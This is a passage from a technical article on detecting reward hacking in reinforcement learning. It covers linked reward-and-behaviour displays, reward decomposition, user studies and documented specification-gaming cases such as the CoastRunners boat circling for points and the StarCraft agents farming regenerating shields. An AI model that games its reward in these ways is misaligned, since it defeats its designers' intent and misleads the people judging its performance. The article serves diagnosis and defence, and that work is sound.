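Metz and colleagues tested VISITOR with six experts, redesigned it, then tested it again with two of the original six and two new ones. The experts first explored the tool freely, then had about 20 minutes for each of three tasks. The tasks were to analyse one agent playing Breakout, describe how an agent's behaviour changed while it learned Seaquest, and compare two agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. Not every expert did all three.

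| Game | What the experts had to notice | How many did |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Critical events, such as the ball breaking through the wall | 8 of 8 |
| Breakout | Shots that the paddle narrowly missed | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | The agent had learned to refill its oxygen | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest | It had to collect divers before it could refill | 2 of 5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Why the reward had stopped rising | 6 of 6 |

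Metz and colleagues call the reward curve a "valuable anchor". Experts used it to find interesting moments, tell episodes apart and move around within them, and then looked at the picture to see what was happening. In Ms. Pac-Man, both agents could get stuck, and most experts noticed that this happened in the same places in different episodes. One concluded that an agent stayed in a corner because there was no immediate reward nearby. This is plausible, but a flat reward trace and a picture of a corner can't confirm it.

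The result for the divers shows that a rule connecting distant events is hard to see even with linked views. In Seaquest the agent shoots enemies for points while its oxygen runs down, and it can refill at the surface only if it has picked up a diver. A single picture shows the refill, but the agent may have picked up the diver much earlier, and the display pairs each reward only with the state at the same step. To discover the rule, a viewer has to know the game already or compare successful attempts with failed ones. A reward hack would probably be just as hard to recognise if its decisive action came long before the reward.

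The experts made less use of the map. They often found it hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming, and most understood it only partly even after a detailed explanation. Two experts did spot the oxygen refills in Seaquest on the map before they saw them anywhere else. In the redesign, Metz and colleagues replaced settings that depended on the zoom level with clearly named options. They also added a view that merges similar stretches of different episodes and highlights where the episodes diverge. The four experts in the second round rated this view 5.5 out of 7 on average.

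The experts also wanted to see two agents side by side, with synchronised replays. In the first round they rated the tool's suitability for comparing agents at 4.4 out of 7. After the redesign the rating was 6.0, but it came from only the two new experts.

Metz and colleagues had no comparison group using ordinary charts and videos, so the study doesn't show how much the links themselves helped. Many participants had also heard of the trick of tunnelling through the wall in Breakout, and none of the tasks involved an agent with a deliberately wrong reward function. The study is good evidence that experts can use such a display to find events and explain a stalled reward curve. Other experiments have tested the separate question of whether people can name the goal an agent has learned.

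### Tools since 2024

Few tools link a reward plot to what the agent was doing. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts only five works in its category of visual toolkits. Some newer software shows rewards and states without fully linking them.

*RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) starts from the problem that rewards may appear to rise while performance falls. The tool plots the states, actions, neural network and rewards on one web page, where the user has to match them by episode number. In the paper's only example, an agent is learning to balance a pole on a cart. From around episode 650, its choices of action became less certain and its rewards more variable. Another plot shows that the gradients, the signals that adjust the network, had almost vanished around episodes 666 to 672. Together, the plots suggest that training failed.

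A reward hack could pass the same checks, because Kalra and colleagues treat steady rewards and confident actions as signs of healthy learning. A marker robot that loops in every episode has a return of exactly 40 each time and chooses its actions with high confidence. RLInspect also removes outliers from the rewards before it analyses them. If one episode in a hundred earned 56 points by circling a marker before finishing, and the rest earned 32, RLInspect would remove the hacked episode's reward as an outlier.

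mjlab comes closer to a linked display. Pressing a key in its desktop viewer opens a live plot of each reward component next to the moving robot. This feature arrived in February 2026. In March the developers added a way to pause and advance one step at a time, and in April the browser-based viewer gained a panel of bars that show each component's average over about the last second. The same viewer now lets users switch between checkpoints without restarting, so they can watch an early and a late policy one after the other.

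The plots and the robot share a clock, but the user can't click on a spike to go back to that moment. The plots also clear when the robot resets, so a reward on the last step, such as the bonus for reaching the goal, may disappear almost as soon as it appears.

mjlab has another feature that a team could adapt for this purpose. It keeps a rolling record of recent states and saves it when the simulation produces invalid numbers, so that the user can replay what led up to the failure. A similar record could save itself whenever a reward component exceeded its expected limit. In the marker example, the designers expected at most 6 points from markers. The looping robot passes this limit on its fourth touch, at step 20, and the recording would already contain three full laps.

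Other recent software lets the user edit a run as well as inspect it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, has an interface that shows a timeline of the agent's thoughts, actions and tool responses. The user can also browse the simulated apps the agent works with, such as an email inbox. To change a run, the user can jump back to an earlier event, edit a thought or tool call, and replay the scenario from there.

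The same operation would be a strong test of a suspected reward hack. An engineer could return the marker robot to step 8, make it drive on to the goal, and compare the reward it earns after that step with what it earned in the original run. This applies the scripted check for a wrong reward to a single decision.

### Choosing which episodes to show

Nobody can watch every episode, so each tool needs a way of choosing some. ReLVis divides each training run into five periods and picks the episode with the median reward from each. This overview shows how typical behaviour changes during training, and a single episode with an unusual reward can't distort it.

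However, the median episode won't show a hack until the hack becomes the majority behaviour. Suppose 100 marker-robot episodes consist of 90 intended runs with a return of 32, nine looping runs with a return of 40, and one run that circles the first marker until step 68 and then finishes, with a return of 56. The median episode is an intended run, and still would be if 49 of the 100 episodes were hacks. ReLVis's larger display, which plots reward on the vertical axis, should reveal the looping runs. It hides squiggles that would overlap others, but the looping runs would appear in a separate band above the intended runs.

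VISITOR computes its map and statistics from all the data, then displays a sample of episodes. A list of agents includes a small reward chart for each sampled episode. Users can pick an episode that looks unusual in its chart or on the map, although a small sample may contain no hack.

Some tools choose individual states instead. *Why?* (2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a display with eight linked panels. When there are too many possible states to show, it selects the most critical ones, where the best action earns much more than a random one. A robot at the top of a staircase is in a critical state because one wrong move would make it fall. But a robot circling a marker could turn round a step late and lose very little, so the display might leave out its whole loop.

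Another approach is to show many behaviours at once and let the viewer notice the odd one. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built such a display in *Interactive Reward Tuning* for people adjusting the weights of a reward function. The user starts with an overview of candidate behaviours, then zooms in and filters them. The researchers argue that the usual method of comparing two behaviours at a time makes no use of people's ability to judge groups. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a similar idea to videos of agents. Both systems collect preferences and do not diagnose faults, but seeing behaviours in groups should help with diagnosis, since a robot driving in circles stands out among 20 that drive straight.

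Bista advises watching episodes with high reward. Among the 100 marker-robot episodes, the first to watch would be the one with a return of 56, but a viewer who skipped to its end would see a success. Sorting by the marker component instead puts the nine looping runs first, with 48 points each, followed by the run that circles and then finishes, with 36. Sorting by each component in turn takes little effort once the subtotals are in the log.

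Bista also recommends measuring how closely reward tracks task performance across episodes, and testing the agent in situations where the two are likely to diverge. An engineer can use the same comparison to choose replays by ranking the episodes by return and separately by a measure of the task, then watching those whose positions differ most. With final distance to the goal as the measure, the looping runs stand out because they have nearly the highest returns but end 8 m from the goal. The run that circles and then finishes does not stand out, so the engineer still needs the marker subtotals to find it.

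## Plotting the rewards an agent expects

Suppose an engineer has a recording of a single lap by the marker robot. The reward trace has two spikes, but it can't show whether the robot had learned to return to the marker or had just steered badly. Many agents choose their actions by predicting how much reward each would bring, and plotting these predictions can help the engineer tell which happened.

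### Splitting the prediction by component

The usual form of this prediction is the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy as usual:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{n \ge 0} \gamma^n \, r_{t+n} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

V(s), from the previous section, is the same prediction as Q but without a fixed first action. In practice, a neural network estimates Q, and in the simplest algorithms the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

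A single number gives no reason for the choice. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing car that swerves, perhaps to get closer to the goal and perhaps to avoid an obstacle. Their remedy is reward decomposition, which means training the agent to predict each reward component separately. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the separate predictions add up to the original one:

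$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i \, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

Each Q_i covers the future reward from component i alone. The agent still chooses its actions by the sum.

Take the marker robot at step 10, when it is 2.5 m from the start. Suppose its policy is to turn back at this point, but to drive to the goal from anywhere further on. If its predictions were perfect, the weighted values without discounting would be:

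| Component | Turn back | Drive on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | −0.5 | 7.5 | −8 |
| Markers | 46 | 4 | +42 |
| Steps | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Goal | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Q | 36.5 | 28.5 | +8 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. It matches the difference between the two complete runs, which are identical up to step 10, but the engineer can read it at step 10, before either run finishes. It shows that the robot turns back because of the markers.

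Four bars are easy to read, but some reward functions have more than ten components. For these, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. Let Δ_i be the difference for component i, and let d be the total size of the negative differences:

$$d = \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i < 0} |\Delta_i|$$

The first half of the explanation is the smallest set of positive differences that adds up to more than d. In the example, d is 8 + 6 + 20 = 34, so the marker difference of 42 is enough alone. The second half shows why every member of that set is necessary. It is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds the sum of the first set without its smallest member. Here, removing the only member leaves a sum of zero, so any one negative difference is enough, and the rule for ties picks the largest, which is the goal. The explanation is therefore "markers, despite the goal",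 which is a fair description of the hack.

The Q-function assumes that the agent departs from its policy for only one action, which can make the bars much less informative. Suppose the robot would also turn back from 2.75 m. Driving on at step 10 would then only delay every later touch by two steps. The robot would lose one touch and end the episode half a metre further forward, so the two actions would differ by only 1.5 points. The goal bonus would be zero in both columns. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes a similar weakness in its own method of showing what would have happened after a different action, because one changed action often makes a negligible difference or is easy to reverse. To see what the robot gives up by circling, the engineer would still need a script that drives it to the goal.

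### Which components affect the choice

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried their display on Lunar Lander, a standard task in which an agent lands a simulated spacecraft. The agent landed safely and consistently. Near the landing pad, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most, the explanation for firing the main engine consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad. The crash penalty and landing bonus hardly affected the agent's decisions anywhere.

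A difference chart can be used to check potential-based shaping. Correct shaping adds the same amount to the discounted return whatever the agent does next, so its bar should be zero for every pair of actions. A large shaping bar means that the shaping is affecting the choice or the prediction is inaccurate. In the marker example, the progress bar is −8 because the simple progress term lacks the correction at the end of the episode.

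Comparing two actions is awkward when an action is a continuous quantity, such as the force in each of a robot's joints. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) instead measures each component's influence. The method calculates the direction in which a small change to the action would raise Q fastest, then repeats the calculation without component i. The influence of i is how much the result changes. A component can have a large predicted value but no influence if the agent will receive the same amount of it whatever action it takes.

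MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the influence of each reward component over an episode for a two-legged robot crossing obstacles. The reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except at two points. At the first, the robot was close to falling into a pit. After the second, it was stuck, and the penalty's influence suggested that it would stand still rather than risk a fall. A plot of received reward would show that the robot had stopped, but not which component kept it from moving.

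### Making the components agree

To train the separate predictions, a designer gives the network one output per component and updates each output with that component's reward. The update also uses the prediction for the next state, so it has to assume some next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues assume the action with the highest total, a⁺, for every component:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow r_i + \gamma \, Q_i(s', a^{+}), \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s', a')$$

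The arrow means training moves the estimate towards the value on the right. The rewards here already include their weights. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that a version of this method that stores its predictions in a table finds the best policy and the correct value of every component.

An earlier method, HRA, calculates each component's prediction as if the next action will be the best one for that component alone. Together, the predictions can describe plans that no single agent could carry out. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure chest and walked into a wall until time ran out. The component bars showed that the gold component had a higher prediction for staying, because taking the treasure would end the episode and staying left time to fetch some gold. The treasure component's prediction was calculated as if the agent would take the treasure on the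 next step. The sum of the two predictions was therefore always higher for waiting than for taking the treasure.

Another method, SARSA, predicts the return of the policy that the agent follows during training, including the random actions it takes to explore. Once training ends and the random actions stop, SARSA's predictions still reflect the reward lost to mistakes that the agent no longer makes.

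### Forecasting each step separately

A component's Q-value shows how much reward the agent expects from that component, but not when. Temporal reward decomposition instead splits the prediction by time. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) train the network to output the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for all later reward. These outputs add up to the Q-value.

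Their introductory example is a drone with two routes. One leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, the other to four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are close, at 3.26 for the treasure and 3.52 for the coins. The step-by-step predictions are very different:

| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
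| Coin route | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Plotting these numbers next to the current state gives a reward trace that runs forwards in time. Towers and colleagues plotted the rewards that agents playing Atari games expected over the next 40 steps. In Space Invaders, the forecast had a peak every eight or nine steps, about as often as the agent could shoot an alien. The nearest peaks were sharp, but later ones spread over several steps because the agent was less certain of their timing.

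They also subtracted the forecast for one action from the forecast for another. In Seaquest, the difference between firing and waiting had one positive spike and one negative spike, then returned to zero, which meant that waiting would only delay the reward.

For the marker robot at step 10, a 40-step forecast would show ten spikes, one every four steps. This would be good evidence that the robot had learned to circle, even if the recording contained only one lap. But the forecast doesn't separate the reward components, so the engineer would have to infer from the spacing that the spikes came from the marker. Towers and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of decomposition in future work. The plots may also be hard for non-experts to use. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), people who saw them picked the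 agent's goal correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### When expected and received rewards differ

After an episode, an engineer can check each prediction against the reward that the component later gave. Both numbers need the same discounting, or an accurate prediction can look badly wrong. At step 10, for example, the marker robot will collect 46 more undiscounted points from markers, but the correct prediction with a discount factor of 0.99 is 30.3.

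A genuine mismatch may mean that the agent lacks information. MacGlashan and colleagues found that a Lunar Lander agent predicted its landing bonus well until the end of the episode, when the prediction stayed flat. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations didn't change during the wait, so it couldn't tell how close the bonus was. The predictions improved greatly when the observations included how long the spacecraft had been still.

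A component that only gives penalties can't have a positive expected return, so any positive prediction for it must be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw huge positive predictions for the speed penalty in an HRA agent. They traced these to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues found positive predictions for a crash penalty and forced them to stay negative. The agent performed no better, but its predictions became easier to interpret. Neither error would be visible in the total predicted return, which can correctly be positive or negative.

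If an agent repeatedly expects a reward that never comes, like the one below the treasure chest, the fault is probably in its training. An unexpected reward may be luck, or the agent may have just stumbled on an exploit that it hasn't yet learned to predict. An established hack usually produces no mismatch because the agent has learned to expect the reward, which is also why its temporal-difference errors are small. The engineer therefore has to check which reward components dominate the predictions, as well as how accurate the predictions are.

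An agent can also make accurate predictions while failing to learn. Early in training, the robot on the obstacle course neither moved forward nor predicted that it would. The penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for progress, which suggested that the penalty was discouraging the robot from trying to walk. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. This significantly increased early progress over ten training runs.

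### What people learn from reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) tested reward component bars on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose what to attack 14 times. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw the reward bars for each possible action, and a third saw the game with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a prediction. The fourth group saw the game with both the bars and the maps. Participants then described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

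Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either display alone. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

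The bars also exposed a fault in the agent's predictions, which included large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. After training, the agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues call this fault "paranoia" and attribute it to SARSA, which had included the random attacks made during training in its predictions. Eight participants noticed the problem, all of whom had seen reward bars, but most people who saw the bars did not mention it.

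Participants also had to predict each of the agent's choices before they saw the explanation for it. At three decision points, the people with both displays did worst and those with neither did best. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so it also matters which decisions people see. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined the bars with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects states in which the choice of action makes a large difference to Q. One study used a driving simulator and had 127 participants, and another used the game Ms. Pac-Man and had 159. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS states or randomly sampled ones, with or without bars. They then judged which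 of two reward components, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane, an agent prioritized.

The bars significantly improved the answers in both studies. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars gave no significant improvement overall. It may have helped in close cases. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and these were the success rates for judging it:

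| States shown | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

The margins of error for 44% and 55% overlap, so this is only weak evidence. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* reports a clearer benefit from combining reward bars with a display of what would have happened after another action. People who saw either one did better than guessing overall, and people who saw both did significantly better still.

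Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have suited the bars too well, since the bars show almost directly which component has the highest value. They also trained their agents with HRA, so the bars may have been a poor guide to the rewards the agents would actually receive. The bars were still a reasonable guide to the agents' preferences, because they showed the numbers the agents used to choose.

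Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested an alternative that needs no reward components. Their program slightly alters a game image to make the agent choose a different action. If removing a ghost makes Ms. Pac-Man take the shortest path to a pill, for example, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. Participants had to identify the objects that mattered most to three agents, for one point each. The 23 people who saw these images averaged 1.65 points, compared with 1.18 for 28 people who saw images from an older method and 0.8 for 30 people who saw no altered images. However, the new images did not help people choose the right agent for a given job. For these three agents, they also changed the action as intended only 46% to 59% of the time.

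Huber and colleagues report that their participants achieved 50% of the maximum score, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. They compare this with 60% for the reward bars in the study by Septon and colleagues. The tasks and agents were different, so this is weak evidence that bars work better. Altered images can explain an existing agent, while reward decomposition usually has to be part of the agent's design.

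### The cost of obtaining the predictions

Building decomposition into an agent makes its learning problem harder. MacGlashan and colleagues' first version performed clearly worse than the standard algorithm it was based on, and they fixed this with two changes. The standard algorithm trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating reward. The first change was to compare the networks' totals instead of comparing each component separately. The second was to use a training method that reduces conflicts between the components. Across eight simulated tasks, the final version slightly outperformed the standard algorithm.

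Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to forecast rewards step by step, as temporal decomposition requires. This had little effect on the agents' scores, and training ran about 10% slower.

The method gives the clearest explanations for agents that choose actions using Q. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the link between predicted rewards and the agent's choices is weaker for algorithms that adjust the policy using the rewards it received. The predictions apply only to the current policy. If the designers halved the marker weight, they could recalculate the bars immediately, but the new bars wouldn't show what the robot would do after retraining.

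Another option is to train a separate predictor afterwards, without changing the agent. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2023), in *CrystalBox*, did this for controllers of video streaming and internet traffic. They ran each finished controller on recorded network conditions, noted how much reward each component later gave, and trained a network to predict these amounts. Some runs began with an action the controller would not normally take, so that the predictor could also learn about the alternatives. On recordings not used in training, the predictor was more accurate than estimates from repeated simulation, and it took under 10 milliseconds to run. Training it together with the controller made one or the other worse.

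Patel and colleagues used the predictor to investigate a streaming controller that lowered picture quality even when conditions looked good. For each such moment, they compared the predicted reward components for lowering the quality with those for keeping it the same. When the stalling penalty had a weight of 100, it was usually the main reason for the drop. At weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often, and stalling was less often the reason.

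A predictor of this kind works best when rewards are frequent, as they are in streaming, because rare rewards provide few examples to learn from. It is also separate from the controller, so it estimates what will follow from each action but may not show why the controller chose one. By contrast, the components inside a decomposed agent are the numbers it uses to choose, even when they are wrong.

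## Faults found by comparing reward with behaviour

People found most documented reward hacks by watching agents that had scored well. Few accounts include a reward trace, so readers usually have to infer it from the reward function and the agent's behaviour.

### The boat and the brick

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course (OpenAI, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

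The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, hitting three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. On a chart of scores alone, it would have looked better at racing than humans.

OpenAI published the score and a video. A reward trace would presumably resemble the marker robot's, with a group of three spikes on every lap, and the position plot beside it would keep returning to the same patch of water. Dharna and colleagues point out that nobody could have found this fault by reading the scoring rule alone. The fault also depended on reappearing targets and a suitable lagoon. OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and having people rate episodes, but did not report a corrected agent.

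The other classic case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a reward for success alone, because random movements almost never stack bricks, so the researchers added rewards for partial progress. In one published version, the arm gets 0.125 per step for having its fingers near the first brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 once the bricks are stacked.

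*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers calculated the grasping component of its reward from the wrong point on a brick. The reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, so the arm flipped the brick over, which raised the underside without lifting the brick. On a plot, the grasping component would have risen and stayed up, much as it would after a real grasp, but the video shows the brick upside down.

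Popov and colleagues found that the fault arose because the reward used the wrong reference point, but they did not describe the correction in detail. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a fuller specification of stacking would require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

The same video shows an arm that picked up the brick and never stacked it. To stack it, the arm would have had to give up the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. This looks like another hack, but it may have been a training fault. If the arm went five steps without reward while placing the brick, it would lose 1.25 points at the published values, then gain an extra 0.75 per step and recover the loss in two steps. A perfect learner would therefore stack the bricks. Popov and colleagues do not give the values in use when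 the arm failed, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Proxy and true reward as agents improve

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote faulty rewards on purpose in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, because measuring how far a proxy and the intended objective can diverge requires knowing both. They used four simulated environments: highway traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine proxies and scored the agents on the reward the researchers had defined as the true one. In the main experiment, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

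| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health cost too small | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
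| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues show the size of the divergence only as curves, with the proxy on the left-hand axis and the true reward on the right. Because the axes have separate scales, the distance between the curves has no meaning in itself. A reader can see only that one curve rises while the other falls, and the network size at which this begins.

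The sudden changes in behaviour matter most to anyone monitoring a training run. In one traffic task, agents controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

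Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 m/s and cover the next kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 22 m/s and take about 45 seconds, while the stopped car is still on the ramp after 300 seconds. Stopping raises the average speed from 20 to 21 m/s, but it also raises the average journey time from 50 to at least 58 seconds. The averages alone don't show why one improves while the other worsens, but a plot of each car's speed would show one car's line at zero.

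For the COVID-19 task, Pan and colleagues placed synchronised plots of intensive-care use and the severity of restrictions side by side. The larger network imposed its strictest rules while few people were in intensive care. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, so the proxy reward was high, but the true reward also included the political damage from restricting people who could see little sign of an epidemic.

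Whether the insulin case is a fault depends on whose objective counts. Agents with larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found the larger network's treatment more expensive overall. At those prices, it must have used more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevented. A patient with good insurance might still prefer that treatment for its lower risk.

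Pan and colleagues tested whether proxy rewards correlate with the true reward, using 30 episodes for each policy they checked. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where hacking occurred. It was usually lower after training than near the start, but still high. This weakens Bista's advice to measure how closely reward tracks performance. Low correlation is a warning, but a proxy can be hacked even when correlation is high.

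Average curves don't catch every exploit either. In Riverraid, the agents were supposed to fly a plane for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Better agents generally survived longer and scored more points, which served as the true reward, so the proxy looked sound. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock kept running, so the plane survived without shooting.

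Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared a policy's choices at each step with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. On the COVID-19 task, one detector reached 88% and another 45%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

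### Crashing, parking and arriving

A designer can also test a reward function before training by calculating what different episodes would earn. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. For nine of the publications, they could estimate the return of three imaginary drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked.

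Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for driving a car to a certain crash than for leaving it parked, though almost anyone would rather leave it parked. This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses 100 for a crash. On a 1 km route, crashing halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, while staying parked earns nothing.

This means that the reward function favours setting off even when the car is certain to crash. It needn't lead a trained car to crash deliberately, because arriving safely would earn 1,000.

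Two reward functions passed this test, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would tolerate. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p \, G_{\text{success}} + (1-p) \, G_{\text{crash}}$$

Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example in which success earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the probability of success is p = 5/6, or five successful drives for every crash. If each route is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km, so a car that crashed every 60 km would have a higher expected return than a parked one. Raising the threshold to 100,000 km would require a crash penalty about 10,000 times the reward for success.

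All nine reward functions allowed more frequent crashes than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues accept that a huge crash penalty can teach the agent never to move. To avoid this, they suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value during training. MacGlashan and colleagues' walking robot benefited from a gradual increase in its penalty for falling.

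This method needs neither a trained agent nor a video, but it tests only the episodes that someone thinks of. For example, few people would have thought to compare a boat race with circling in a lagoon. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend a second check after training, which involves taking an episode with undesirable behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. The scripted check for a wrong reward works in much the same way.

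Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers and suspect that the designers had already removed them. Designers from eight papers described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight reward functions had been adjusted until the agent behaved acceptably. This removes the faults that appear with one learning algorithm and one length of training, but a longer final training run, which Knox and colleagues suspect is common, may reveal others. In one mild fault that remained, a racing car kept to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line, because its reward encouraged this.

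Many of the papers also omitted the returns needed to compare reward with behaviour. Eight of the ten that Knox and colleagues examined most closely used shaping rewards, and only three of those eight reported returns. The other five gave only separate measures of performance, such as collisions. Readers could see that a car crashed often, but couldn't tell whether crashing had earned it a high return or it had learned badly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the complaint that driving researchers pay too little attention to reward design.

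Muslimani and colleagues score the comparison of episodes from −1 to 1. They count the pairs that a person and the reward function rank the same way, subtract the pairs they rank differently, and adjust for ties. A reward function that puts success first but ranks crashing above parking ranks two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, for a score of 0.33. The score doesn't measure how serious the incorrect ranking is.

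### Recent cases from games and robotics

Dharna and colleagues report two more cases from games. In the first, Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, the program stored screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen was different enough from all of them. The agent quickly left the starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden found that moving water, flowers and wandering characters there kept producing new screens. A trace would show novelty rewards arriving steadily while the agent's position on the map hardly changed. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

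The second case comes from the same StarCraft II benchmark whose agents ran off the battlefield. The designers rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and attacked again instead of killing the enemy. The damage component would look excellent, but if an enemy starts with 100 points of health and 100 of shields, a normal kill can earn only about 200 points of damage, so a subtotal of 1,000 would reveal the exploit. The researchers later patched it.

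*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid trained to walk over rough ground. Bora had removed a penalty on the waist joint because it came from the settings for a different robot, one that turns at the hips. The humanoid then walked with its waist twisted to the joint's 45° limit at every step.

The faulty policy looked better than the corrected one in every logged statistic. It fell in 2.8% of cases instead of 5.3%, and its reward was 27.4 compared with 25.7, though the rewards are not strictly comparable because the correction changed the reward function. Plotting the reward components wouldn't have helped either, because no component covered the waist. The fault was obvious only in the plot of the waist joint's angle, which was a flat line at the joint's limit. Bora's final version rewards the robot for keeping its waist close to a target angle.

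Another policy crept forwards when the command was to stand still. Its reward for matching the commanded speed had a common form, which for a command of zero becomes

$$r = \exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$$

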